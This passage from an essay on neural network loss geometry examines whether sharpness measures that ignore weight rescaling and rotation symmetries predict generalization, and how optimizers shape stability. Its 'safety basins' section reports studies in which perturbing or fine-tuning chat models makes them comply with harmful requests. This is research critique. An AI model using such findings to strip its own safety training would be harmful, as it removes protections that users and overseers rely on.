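Ordinary sharpness measures use Euclidean distance in weight space, so a step of 0.1 counts the same whether the weight is 10 or 0.1. This is why (10, 0.1) looked about fifty times as sharp as (1, 1), although both compute the same function. Several groups have since changed how far each weight may move, so that equivalent networks get the same score. Their measures allow a fairer test of the flatness claim. If rescaling was the problem with the old measures, the new ones should predict generalization better.

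### Steps in proportion to the weights

Kwon and colleagues introduced adaptive sharpness in 2021. It measures each step relative to the weight it changes. In the notation of Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, slightly simplified, the worst-case version is

S(θ) = max L(θ + δ) − L(θ), over all steps δ with ‖δ/|θ|‖ ≤ ρ,

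where θ is the list of all weights, the division is entry by entry, and ρ is the radius of the search. An average-case version draws each δᵢ from a normal distribution with standard deviation ρ|θᵢ| and takes the mean rise in loss.

This measure is invariant when multiplying each weight θᵢ by a fixed nonzero factor cᵢ leaves the function unchanged for every θ. Any step δ from the rescaled point can be written as δᵢ = cᵢδ′ᵢ, where δ′ is a step from the original point. Its relative size is |cᵢδ′ᵢ|/|cᵢθᵢ| = |δ′ᵢ|/|θᵢ|, so δ is allowed at the rescaled point exactly when δ′ is allowed at the original one. The stepped weights are cᵢ(θᵢ + δ′ᵢ), which compute the same function as θ + δ′. The maximum is therefore taken over the same functions at both points, so its value is the same.

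In the two-weight network, a relative step changes w to w(1 + s) and a to a(1 + t), with s² + t² ≤ ρ². Since aw = 1 at a perfect solution, the new output at x = 1 is (1 + s)(1 + t), which depends on neither w nor a. For small steps the loss is about ½(s + t)², which reaches its maximum of ρ² at s = t = ρ/√2. A curvature of λ would give a maximum loss of ½λρ², so the adaptive sharpness corresponds to a curvature of 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The Hessian gives the same answer if we multiply each entry by the sizes of the two weights it refers to. All four entries then equal a²w² = 1, so the eigenvalues are 2 and 0.

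This invariance covers reordering neurons and every rescaling of individual weights that preserves the network's function. Andriushchenko and colleagues check that it includes the scaling symmetries of ReLU and batch normalization, and the rescaling of a transformer's queries and keys by inverse factors. With GELU, both the symmetry and the invariance are approximate.

It doesn't cover changes that mix weights, and attention has many of those. Take a head of width 2 that attends only to its own token, reads a single number and writes a single number. Its output for x = 1 is W_O W_V, and suppose the desired output is 1. The following settings are all equivalent under the invertible matrix N that attention allows between values and outputs:

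| W_V | W_O | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (11, −10) | 223 | 442 |

The change from the first row to the second is a rotation. It leaves ordinary sharpness unchanged, since rotations preserve Euclidean length, but it changes adaptive sharpness. Correcting for scaling therefore removes the rotation invariance that ordinary sharpness has.

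Adaptive sharpness also depends on the coordinates. With p = aw and q = w as the parameters, it gives a curvature of 1 at both points instead of 2. Like ordinary sharpness, it changes when a classifier's final layer is scaled up, even though the predicted labels stay the same. To address this, Andriushchenko and colleagues also compute sharpness after dividing each example's output scores by their standard deviation.

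*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka et al., 2021) derives another measure, relative flatness, from a bound on the generalization gap. Part of the bound concerns how robust the loss is to changes in a layer's features. For each pair of neurons in a layer, relative flatness multiplies the dot product of their weight vectors by the trace of the Hessian block for that pair, then sums the products. For the incoming weight of the two-weight network, this is w² times a², which is 1 at every perfect solution. Rescaling the layer doesn't change the measure, because the dot products grow by the same factor by which the curvature shrinks.

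### Correcting the Hessian with a metric

Kristiadi and colleagues deal with changes of coordinates by replacing the Hessian H with G⁻¹H, where the matrix G is the metric. With J the matrix of derivatives as before, H becomes JᵀHJ at a minimum, and G becomes JᵀGJ in the same way. The product becomes

(JᵀGJ)⁻¹(JᵀHJ) = J⁻¹(G⁻¹H)J.

The determinant of the right-hand side is det(J⁻¹)·det(G⁻¹H)·det(J), and the outer factors cancel. The trace and eigenvalues are also unchanged, which matters because the determinant can't be used to compare minima in a network with a continuous symmetry. The loss is constant along the orbit, so H has a zero eigenvalue and the determinant is zero at every minimum.

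For the two-weight network, converting the Euclidean metric to the coordinates (p, q) recovers the original traces, 2 and 100.01, so sharpness still differs between the two equivalent networks.

The proof works for any positive-definite G, so the arbitrariness moves into the choice of G. Here is the trace of G⁻¹H for three legitimate metrics:

| Metric | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean in (w, a) | 2 | 100.01 |
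| Steps relative to each weight | 2 | 2 |
| Euclidean in the coordinates P = w(aw − 1) and q = w | 1 | 0.01 |

The values in each row are the same in all coordinate systems if G is converted properly. But (10, 0.1) is the sharper network in the first row and the flatter one in the last. A sharpness measure can describe the function only if G itself is unchanged along each orbit.

The Fisher information matrix seems a natural candidate because it depends on how the model's predicted probabilities respond to the weights. It is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the log-probability that the model assigns to an outcome. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines sharpness as the trace of G⁻¹H, where G is the Fisher matrix, and presents this measure as an answer to Dinh and colleagues.

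Their proof needs G to have an inverse, but Kristiadi and colleagues had already pointed out that the Fisher matrix of an overparameterized network doesn't have one. If we treat the output of the two-weight network as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, its Fisher matrix at a perfect solution equals the Hessian, whose determinant is zero. A step along the hyperbola changes no prediction, so the Fisher matrix gives it length zero, as it does for a step along any continuous symmetry.

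In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues keep only the diagonal entries and add a small constant λ to each before dividing. They acknowledge that the result is only approximately invariant. With λ = 0.01, this estimate is 1.98 at (1, 1) and 1.50 at (10, 0.1). In a plain ReLU network, the output is piecewise linear in any single weight, so with their cross-entropy loss the diagonal entries of the Hessian and the Fisher matrix are equal on the same inputs. The estimate is then a soft count of the weights whose Fisher entry is well above λ. Ahmed and colleagues report that it tracks generalization better than Euclidean sharpness in small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but even if it does, that would be weak evidence about flatness.

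### Measuring between orbits

In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) build in the symmetry by treating each orbit as a single point in a space called the quotient. At any setting of the weights, steps along the orbit don't change the function. Steps perpendicular to the orbit, which they call horizontal, lead to other orbits. Geodesic sharpness is the largest increase in loss after a horizontal step of length at most ρ. The step follows a geodesic, which is the equivalent of a straight line under the chosen metric.

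In the two-weight network, a step along the orbit raises w and lowers a by the same proportion. A horizontal step changes both in the same direction by the same proportion B. Under the metric that measures steps relative to each weight, the geodesic ends at (we^B, ae^B), so the product aw is multiplied by e^(2B). With ρ = 0.1, the highest loss reached from every perfect solution is 0.0115. Adaptive sharpness, which uses straight-line steps, gives 0.0107. The two measures agree as ρ shrinks to zero.

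For attention, da Silva and colleagues need a metric that no invertible matrix M between queries and keys can affect. One of their choices gives a step Δ in the query matrix the squared length

tr(Δᵀ(W_Q W_Qᵀ)⁻¹Δ),

and treats the key matrix in the same way. When W_Q becomes MW_Q, the step becomes MΔ, and the expression turns into tr(ΔᵀMᵀ(MW_Q W_QᵀMᵀ)⁻¹MΔ), in which every M cancels. The other choice, the mixed metric, puts W_K W_Kᵀ in the middle without inverting it. The keys change by the inverse transpose of M, so this cancels as well. The value and output matrices get the same treatment.

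To compute geodesic sharpness, da Silva and colleagues approximate the geodesics in attention layers with the first two terms of a series, because no formula for them is known. They also add a small constant in case a matrix lacks full rank. Under suitable metrics, the first term of the series alone gives existing adaptive measures. All other weights keep the rule of adaptive sharpness, so rotating the residual stream can still change the result. Geodesic sharpness therefore covers a much larger class of function-preserving changes than adaptive sharpness, but not all of them.

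*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) applies the quotient idea to networks with one hidden layer. It attributes part of the degeneracy of the loss surface to the representation, as with the zero eigenvalue along our hyperbola. It also covers activations with σ(cz) = c^p σ(z), such as the square of a ReLU, for which p = 2. When the incoming weights are scaled by c, the outgoing weight must then be divided by c^p instead of c to keep the function the same.

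### Adaptive sharpness on larger models

Earlier evidence for adaptive sharpness came from small image datasets. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on larger models, mostly transformers. They asked whether sharpness correlates with test error and whether the flattest models have low test error, which could be true even without a correlation. They measured correlation with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that sharpness and test error rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A positive τ means that flatter models tend to make fewer errors.

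The experiments began with 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet with different data augmentation, weight decay and dropout settings. Test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. With normalized output scores, sharpness separated the models trained with dropout or a similar technique from the rest, without a corresponding difference in test error. Without normalization, the flattest models tended to have the highest error. Models first trained on a larger version of ImageNet generalized much better, though they were as sharp as the others or sharper.

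The next test used 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. All but one had been fine-tuned on ImageNet with random training settings. Sharpness did not predict which versions had the lowest error on ordinary ImageNet test images. Flatter models did consistently worse on sketches, artistic renditions and deliberately hard photographs.

The language experiment used 50 copies of BERT that differed only in their random seeds, each fine-tuned on the MNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All did about equally well on MNLI's own test sentences, but on one type of sentence built to expose shortcuts, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. No correlation with sharpness exceeded 0.04.

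Andriushchenko and colleagues considered whether the size of the data, the architecture or incomplete training explained the results. They trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same augmentation settings, flatter models had lower test error. Across all the ResNets, the rank correlation τ between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalized the scores. For the transformers without normalization, it was −0.68.

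Sharpness did correlate with the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Higher rates went with flatter minima in both architectures. They often help when a ResNet trains from scratch, but in fine-tuning they can destroy useful features from pretraining, which would explain why flatter CLIP models did worse on unusual images. So sharpness can look like a cause of good generalization in one experiment and of bad generalization in another, because it reflects the learning rate, whose effect on generalization differs between them.

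### Stronger correlations with both signs

Da Silva and colleagues suspected that adaptive sharpness failed on transformers because it misses most of the attention symmetries. They reused the 72 CLIP models and 35 of the fine-tuned BERT models. They also trained 50 diagonal networks, which are linear models whose coefficients are each the product of two weights. In the data for these networks, 90% of the true coefficients were zero. The table gives τ between sharpness and the generalization gap, which for the diagonal networks is the test loss.

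| Setting | Adaptive | Geodesic, relative metric | Geodesic, mixed metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| BERT on MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Diagonal networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |

The geodesic measures have the stronger correlation in every row. For 35 pairs of unrelated numbers, τ would have a standard deviation of about 0.12, so the MNLI result for adaptive sharpness is indistinguishable from zero, while a τ of 0.38 would be unlikely by chance. This is decent support for the idea that a relationship was hidden because earlier measures neglected symmetries, although each row covers only one task and one family of models.

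But the relationship doesn't always go in the direction the flatness argument predicts. On MNLI, τ is positive, so flatter models tend to have smaller gaps. On ImageNet, τ is −0.71, so the sharper model has the smaller gap in about 85% of pairs. The sharper diagonal networks also have lower test loss.

A model with a small gap on ImageNet can still make many mistakes if it barely fits its training data. One possible explanation for the negative sign is that models that fit the training images more tightly become very confident on them, which flattens the cross-entropy loss and widens the gap. Da Silva and colleagues don't explain the sign, and say that this limits the measure's use for prediction.

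I think "limits" understates the problem for anyone who wants to use flatness as evidence. One can't tell from geodesic sharpness which of two new models should generalize better without knowing the sign of the correlation for that task, and finding the sign takes test results from similar models. A strong negative correlation contradicts "flatter is better" for that setting. Poor measurement could have explained a weak correlation, but the better measure made this one more negative.

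### Larger steps and a second factor

*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the size of the steps matters at least as much as the invariance. It pairs four sharpness measures, all unaffected by rescaling, with four measures of complexity. It then compares trained models two at a time, where one is both flatter and less complex than the other, and counts how often that model still has the larger generalization gap. This contradiction rate would be about 50% if the measures carried no information.

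The sharpness measures use either the curvature exactly at the minimum or large random steps, with a standard deviation of half each weight's size. The table gives contradiction rates for the trace and its large-step counterpart. The parameter norm is the length of the weight vector. The function norm is the size of the model's output scores on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting each input's mean score, so it depends only on the function.

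| Network | Complexity measure | Curvature at the minimum | Large steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no batch normalization | parameter norm | 49.5% | 3.4% |
| VGG-13, no batch normalization | parameter norm | 61.0% | 3.0% |
| ResNet-18, no batch normalization | function norm | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG-13, no batch normalization | function norm | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Vision transformer, trained with AdamW | function norm | 40.6% | 9.4% |
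| WideResNet, no batch normalization | function norm | 27.7% | 31.3% |

In the first two rows, the measures in both columns are unchanged by rescaling, but those in one column are useless for predicting generalization, while those in the other predict it very well. The Hessian's quadratic approximation describes the loss only in a tiny neighbourhood, and whatever matters for generalization in these networks seems to lie further out. With the function norm, the choice of sharpness measure makes little difference for ResNet-18 and VGG-13, so the norm may explain much of the predictive success there. None of the sixteen combinations worked well for WideResNet without batch normalization.

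The sign is unstable here too. Cheng and colleagues fitted a linear model to the transformer's generalization gap, with sharpness and the function norm as the two factors. The coefficient on the trace was negative at the minimum and positive for large steps, while the coefficient on the top eigenvalue stayed negative for large steps.

These results are more encouraging for flatness than those of Andriushchenko and colleagues, but the two studies ask different questions. Cheng and colleagues predict the gap in loss among models with low training loss, using a second factor as well as sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues mainly predict test error from sharpness alone, and not all of their larger models reached low training error. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried several radii and found no consistent relationship. A good next test would be to combine large-step sharpness with a function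 norm on ImageNet-sized models.

Cheng and colleagues also show that a quantity can predict well without being invariant. For WideResNet with batch normalization, the parameter norm and large-step trace had a contradiction rate of 2.1%, close to the 1.7% for the function norm. Rescaling the weights could make the parameter norm a poor predictor, but SGD with weight decay may prevent this by keeping the weights of trained models at comparable scales. When Cheng and colleagues pooled four architectures, the rate rose to 29.9% with the parameter norm, compared with 2.1% with the function norm.

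A measure's name doesn't reliably show whether it has been corrected. The benchmark *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) includes a measure called "adaptive.sharpness", which divides sharpness by the radius and takes the largest value over several radii. This makes the result less sensitive to the choice of radius, but unlike the measure Kwon and colleagues proposed, it doesn't scale the steps by the weights.

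### Two invariant measures can disagree

Diagonal networks are simple enough to show exactly what invariant sharpness measures. Their output is Σuᵢvᵢxᵢ, so the function depends only on the coefficients βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Andriushchenko and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled, and choose a particular scaling of the steps. Near a perfect fit, average-case adaptive sharpness is then proportional to Σ|βᵢ| and worst-case adaptive sharpness to the largest |βᵢ|, so both depend only on the function.

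A function with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) is flatter on average than one with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), because its coefficients sum to 1 rather than 2. The second function is flatter in the worst case, because its largest coefficient is 0.5 rather than 1. A small sum is a good sign if most of the true coefficients are zero, while a small maximum is a better one if they are all about the same size. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such networks on sparse data and found that the average-case measure correlated with test loss, with τ of about 0.8, and that the average-case and worst-case measures could move in opposite directions.

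This also suggests why sharper diagonal networks did better in da Silva and colleagues' experiments, which used worst-case measures on sparse data. On such data, a network that has found the few large coefficients has a high maximum, so it counts as sharp.

The argument that flatness leads to generalization needs a sharpness measure that is invariant under the symmetries of the weights, but invariance isn't enough. Many measures are invariant, and it depends on the data which of them predicts generalization and whether lower sharpness predicts better or worse generalization.

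## Claims about training, where coordinates matter

Rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness even when the function stays the same. This sensitivity makes sharpness poor evidence about the function, but it is useful for questions about training, because an optimizer works on the stored weights and behaves very differently near (1, 1) than near (10, 0.1).

### The distance inside gradient descent

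Gradient descent replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L, where ∇L is the list of slopes and η is the step size. Equivalently, it picks the step δ that minimizes

∇L·δ + ‖δ‖²/(2η).

The first term is the predicted change in loss, and the second penalizes the distance moved. In *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026) build a family of optimizers by putting different measures of length into this formula. Euclidean length gives ordinary gradient descent, so anyone who runs it has chosen a metric, usually without mentioning it.

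In the two-weight network, let r = aw − 1 be the error. The slope of the loss is ra for w and rw for a, so a small step changes the output by about −ηr(w² + a²). The factor w² + a² is 1.25 at (1, 0.5) and 100 at (10, 0.05). This is why one step of gradient descent barely moved the first network and nearly solved the problem for the second. Other optimizers treat the two starting points differently. The table gives the output at x = 1 after one step of size 0.01, starting from 0.5.

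| Optimizer | From (1, 0.5) | From (10, 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.506 | 1.000 |
| Adam | 0.515 | 0.601 |
| Natural gradient | 0.505 | 0.505 |

Adam divides each slope by a running average of that slope's recent size, so on its first step every weight moves by about η, however steep the loss is. Natural gradient descent uses the Fisher matrix as its metric, so it measures a step by how much the predictions change. (Since that matrix has no inverse here, the table uses the pseudo-inverse.)

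In *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2023) occasionally apply a symmetry during training that moves the weights to an equivalent point where the loss is the same but steeper. This "teleportation" sped up SGD, Adam and several other optimizers. Moving to flatter points instead had a negligible effect on the validation loss. That result is useful evidence in the dispute about flatness, because the move changes sharpness without changing the training loss.

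A change of coordinates can also change the path that training takes. In the coordinates p = aw and q = w, the loss depends only on p, so gradient descent changes only p. Starting from (w, a) = (1, 0.5), it ends at (1, 1), whereas in the original coordinates it ends near (1.20, 0.83). As with sharpness, converting the metric G removes the difference. Kristiadi and colleagues show this for gradient flow, dθ/dt = −G⁻¹∇L, which is the limit of very small steps. Theו result holds for any metric, so natural gradient isn't the only invariant method. Its practical advantage is that standard software recomputes the Fisher matrix in whatever coordinates the model uses, which converts the metric automatically. With finite steps, the paths in general agree only approximately, and the agreement gets worse as the steps get larger.

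Adam depends on the axes as well as the scale. If the slopes are (10, 0.1), its first step moves both weights by the same amount. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along the gradient, its first step goes straight down the gradient. Rotating the axes doesn't change gradient descent, so Adam is one candidate explanation for why some axes in a trained network are special. Gong and colleagues show that several other recent optimizers, including Muon, amount to applying a rule similar to Adam's in rotated coordinates. In their experiments, the choice of rotation affected training efficiency more than the choice of rule.

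### Which minima a step size allows

Near a minimum, gradient descent with step size η multiplies the error along a direction with curvature λ by 1 − ηλ at each step. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so λ must be below 2/η. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20.

At (1, 1) the curvature is 2, and each step multiplies a small error by 0.8, so the error shrinks toward zero. At (10, 0.1) the curvature is 100.01, and each step multiplies a small error by about −9. Starting from (10, 0.101), where the output is 1.01, the next four outputs are 0.91, 1.81, −6.3 and 63. The next step makes w negative, which switches the ReLU off at x = 1, so the gradient is zero and the output stays at 0. Both minima compute max(0, x), but gradient descent with this step size can settle at only the first.

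Training can recover from a milder violation. Starting from (5, 0.202), where the curvature is about 25, the swings in the output grow for around 15 steps and then settle. The weights end near (3.57, 0.28), where the curvature is 12.8. The curvature falls because each step of gradient descent multiplies w² − a² by exactly 1 − η²r². As long as η|r| is below 1, large errors make the two weights more equal in size, and among perfect solutions the more balanced ones are flatter.

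Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that ordinary networks train at this limit. They used the whole training set for each step of gradient descent and tracked the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, where η is the step size, then hovered at or just above that value while the loss fluctuated but fell over the long run. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training, sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped near the new limit of 300. In an image classifier trained with almost infinitely small steps, which effectively remove the limit, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

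It is still unexplained why sharpness rises during training, but there is a good account of why it stops rising. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) builds on a calculation that expands the loss to third order. If the weights swing back and forth by x along the steepest direction, the first-order effects of the swings cancel, but a term of about ½x² times the slope of the sharpness remains. The swings therefore push the weights towards lower sharpness until the swings die down. Cohen and colleagues use this to derive an equation for the averaged path of the weights, which accurately predicts the loss curves of real networks.

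The two-weight network ended at 12.8, well below its limit of 20, while real networks stay close to theirs. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that matrix factorization and two-layer models often end with such a gap, and they construct a different simple function that ends just below the limit.

With random batches, sharpness doesn't level off at a fixed value, but the 2021 paper cites earlier experiments in which larger steps and smaller batches kept it lower. This could explain why Keskar and colleagues found flatter minima in their small-batch runs, though the 2021 paper explicitly makes no claim about generalization.

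### Every optimizer has its own sharpness

The limit of 2/η applies to the ordinary Hessian only if the optimizer is plain gradient descent. Suppose we rescale (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) and also convert the optimizer, making its learning rate a hundred times as large for w and a hundred times as small for a. Training then follows the same sequence of functions, and the curvature in the optimizer's own metric is 2 at both points. The best reply to the rescaling counterexample is that it changes the weights but keeps the optimizer, so it describes a real difference in training. Sharpness depends on both the network and its optimizer, and a claim about stability survives rescaling if both are converted.

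For Adam, the relevant quantity is the top eigenvalue of P⁻¹H, where P is the diagonal matrix of the numbers by which Adam divides the slopes. If s is the typical recent error in the two-weight network, this eigenvalue is (w + a)/s. It is about five times as large at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), while the ordinary sharpness is about fifty times as large. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) reports that in image classifiers this preconditioned sharpness settles at 38/η with Adam's usual momentum setting, while the ordinary sharpness usually keeps rising. By adjusting P, Adam can enter regions of high curvature where gradient descent can't stay. So a difference in ordinary sharpness between a network trained with Adam and one trained with SGD partly reflects the choice of optimizer.

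Islamov and colleagues extend the idea to optimizers whose distance isn't based on an inner product. They define sharpness as the largest value of dᵀHd among steps d of length 1 in the optimizer's norm. One of these optimizers measures a step by its largest entry and moves every weight by the same amount. When they used it to train a network on CIFAR-10, the sharpness defined by its norm levelled off near 2/η, while the ordinary sharpness stayed well below that.

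For such optimizers, crossing the limit may make only some starting points unstable. With an inner-product norm on a quadratic loss, almost every starting point diverges once the step size exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness. Zaika and Shumaylov (2026) prove in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* that no other smooth, strongly curved norm guarantees this for every such loss. In one of their examples with two weights, the first limit is a step size of 4/3, but training with step sizes between 4/3 and 2 still converges from about a third of the starting directions they plot.

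Sharpness in real training can also be far from the predicted limit. Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 13 optimizers and divided the measured sharpness by each optimizer's predicted limit. The ratio ranged from 0.79 to 21.07 and was highest for AdaGrad. For plain gradient descent, it rose from 0.90 to 1.62 as the step size increased. They propose using the curvature along the step the optimizer actually takes, which brings the ratios down to about 1 or below. This helps with diagnosis, but part of the agreement is guaranteed because the loss falls if and only if their ratio is below 1.

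Changing the optimizer may also matter only late in training. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that, on a single problem, many optimizers produced nearly the same loss and sharpness curves until they neared the limit.

### The parameterization can choose the function

In the two-weight network, every perfect solution with positive weights computes the same function. Larger networks can usually fit their training data with many different functions, and the one that training finds can then depend on the coordinates.

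A linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fits the single training example x = (2, 1), with desired output 2, whenever 2w₁ + w₂ = 2. The slopes of the loss with respect to w₁ and w₂ are always in the ratio 2 to 1, so gradient flow from zero can reach only multiples of (2, 1). It stops at (0.8, 0.4), the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, study the same model with each coefficient written as w = u² − v², which can represent exactly the same functions. They start every u and v at the same value α, so the model again begins at zero, and they derive a formula for where gradient flow ends. The formula gives the following results for this example.

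| Starting value α | Learned (w₁, w₂) | Prediction for x = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.800, 0.400) | 0.400 |
| 1 | (0.803, 0.394) | 0.394 |
| 0.1 | (0.952, 0.097) | 0.097 |
| 0.01 | (0.995, 0.010) | 0.010 |

As α shrinks, the solution approaches (1, 0), which has the smallest sum of absolute values. The product uv stays at α² during training, so w moves 4√(w² + 4α⁴) times as fast as it would under plain gradient flow. If α is large, this factor is nearly constant and the new parameterization changes only the speed. If α is tiny, the factor is nearly proportional to |w|, so the coefficient with the steeper slope grows faster and fits the example before the other has grown much.

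The initialization scale α affects how much data a model needs. If only r of d coefficients are non-zero, training from a tiny α takes on the order of r log d examples, whereas training from a large α takes on the order of d. But α may have to be exponentially small to come close to the r log d case, so Woodworth and colleagues suggest that experiments may rarely reach it.

Even a function-preserving change made before training can alter the function that training finds. Suppose two networks have coefficients that are each a product uv, as in the diagonal networks of the previous section. The first starts with u = v = 0.01 for both coefficients, and the second starts with u = 1 and v = 0.0001. Rescaling turns one into the other, so they initially compute the same function. Gradient flow takes the coefficients of the first to (0.995, 0.010) and those of the second to (0.829, 0.342). For the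 input (0, 1), the trained networks therefore predict 0.010 and 0.342. They differ because u² − v² stays constant during gradient flow, and a large value makes the coefficients move at nearly constant speed, as a large α does. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) analyzes this effect in general and finds that balanced starts do best when the true coefficients are sparse.

These results are evidence that the choice of coordinates is more than a matter of notation. If the initial weights and the optimizer are part of the description of a network, they are also part of the explanation of how it generalizes.

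### Weight decay and sharpness-aware training

Weight decay adds a penalty such as ½γ(w² + a²) to the loss. On the curve aw = 1, this penalty is smallest at (1, 1). For a ReLU neuron with many weights, it is smallest where the sum of squares of the incoming weights equals that of the outgoing weights. The incoming weights include the bias if it is penalized.

Training moves towards that point at a predictable rate. Under gradient flow, the loss leaves the imbalance w² − a² unchanged, and the penalty shrinks it in proportion to e^(−2γt). With γ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.01, the imbalance halves about every 3,500 steps, whatever the training example is. A network that begins at (10, 0.1) therefore moves to a point near (1, 1) while its function hardly changes. Its sharpness falls by a factor of about fifty, and someone who tracked only the sharpness might conclude that the network had become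 simpler. This calculation requires the loss terms for the two weights to cancel, which they generally don't with Adam.

Weight decay also slightly lowers the stability limit. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) show in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* that the limit for gradient descent becomes 2/η − γ. With step size η = 0.1 and weight decay γ = 0.01, it drops from 20 to 19.99.

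Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, optimizes directly for flat regions. At each step it estimates where the loss is highest within a small distance ρ of the current weights, then updates the weights using the gradient there. With Euclidean distance and ρ = 0.05, the highest loss is about 0.0025 within that distance of (1, 1) and 0.125 within that distance of (10, 0.1). SAM can therefore lower its objective by moving along the orbit without changing the function. Using the relative steps of adaptive sharpness removes this advantage.

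### Safety basins

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken that training. One proposed explanation uses the geometry of weight space. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open chat models in random directions and measured how often the models complied with 80 harmful requests. Each model stayed about as safe as before within a certain distance of its original weights, a region the paper calls a "safety basin". Beyond that distance, safety dropped almost all at once. General ability declined gradually.

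Peng and colleagues' score, VISAGE, is the average safety margin over random moves of up to half the size of the weights. It ranks LLaMA3-8B-instruct first, then LLaMA2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B-instruct and Vicuna-7B. On a longer list of 520 requests, the unmodified LLaMA3 model complied with 0.38%, LLaMA2 with 0.19%, Mistral with 1.15% and Vicuna with 2.5%. This test puts the two LLaMA models in the opposite order, so the score provides some information that ordinary safety tests don't. Peng and colleagues report that models with higher scores stay safer after fine-tuning.

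This measurement improves on plain Euclidean distance by scaling the random step in each layer to the size of that layer's weights. Multiplying one whole layer by a constant and dividing the next by it therefore leaves the basin unchanged, as does reordering neurons. But rescaling a single neuron changes it. In a layer of 10,000 neurons whose incoming weight vectors all have length 1, the size of the layer's weights is 100. Multiplying one neuron's incoming weights by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 raises that size to about 1,005, so a random step of the same nominal size disturbs the other 9,999 neurons ten times as much. In the linear branch of a gated layer, this rescaling doesn't change the model's answers, yet the basin would look narrower. Basin width is therefore not a property of the model's behaviour, though it may still be a fair comparison between models that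 nobody has rescaled in this way.

The measurement doesn't involve an optimizer, which is a bigger problem for claims about fine-tuning. In a model with billions of weights, a random step has almost no component along any particular direction, so a basin can be wide in nearly all random directions and narrow in the one that fine-tuning takes. Peng and colleagues themselves start from earlier findings that fine-tuning on a few examples can undo safety training. The link between VISAGE and safety after fine-tuning is therefore a pattern observed in four models, and the geometry alone doesn't guarantee it.

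*AsFT* (2025) proposes keeping fine-tuning inside a "narrow safety basin". Its formal definition also uses random directions, but scales each one to length 1 rather than to match the size of each layer. The basin's width is therefore measured in ordinary Euclidean distance, and rescaling whole layers can change it too. Widths from the two papers aren't comparable without a conversion, so a "wide" basin in one doesn't contradict a "narrow" basin in the other.

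The same questions apply to using SAM or a similar method to train for flatness so that safety training or the removal of dangerous knowledge lasts through fine-tuning. Flatness can affect how well these changes last. For a given error, small steps of gradient descent change the output of the two-weight network about fifty times as slowly near (1, 1) as near (10, 0.1). With natural gradient descent, the two rates are the same. A test of durability with one optimizer and one step size therefore supports a claim about that kind of fine-tuning. If a developer releases the weights, other people choose the optimizer, so the claim has to hold for their choices too.

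Kalra and colleagues use a measurement that avoids some of these problems. They take the update that fine-tuning is about to make and find the smallest step size at which it would raise the loss on the original pretraining data. That step size marks the edge of the "pretrained basin" along the path the optimizer follows, and finding it takes only five or six evaluations of the loss. In their experiments, fine-tuned models did better on a test of general knowledge and reasoning when the step size kept them inside the basin, but better on school mathematics when they left it. Replacing the pretraining loss with a measure of safety would give the largest next step that a particular kind of fine-tuning could take before making the model less safe.

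## Measures of simplicity: norms, description length and the learning coefficient

In the classic argument for flat minima, flatness is a sign that a network is simple. Other measures are meant to capture simplicity more directly, using the number of weights, their size, or the length of a description of the network. As with sharpness, the test for each is whether equivalent networks get the same score.

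### Parameter counts and norms

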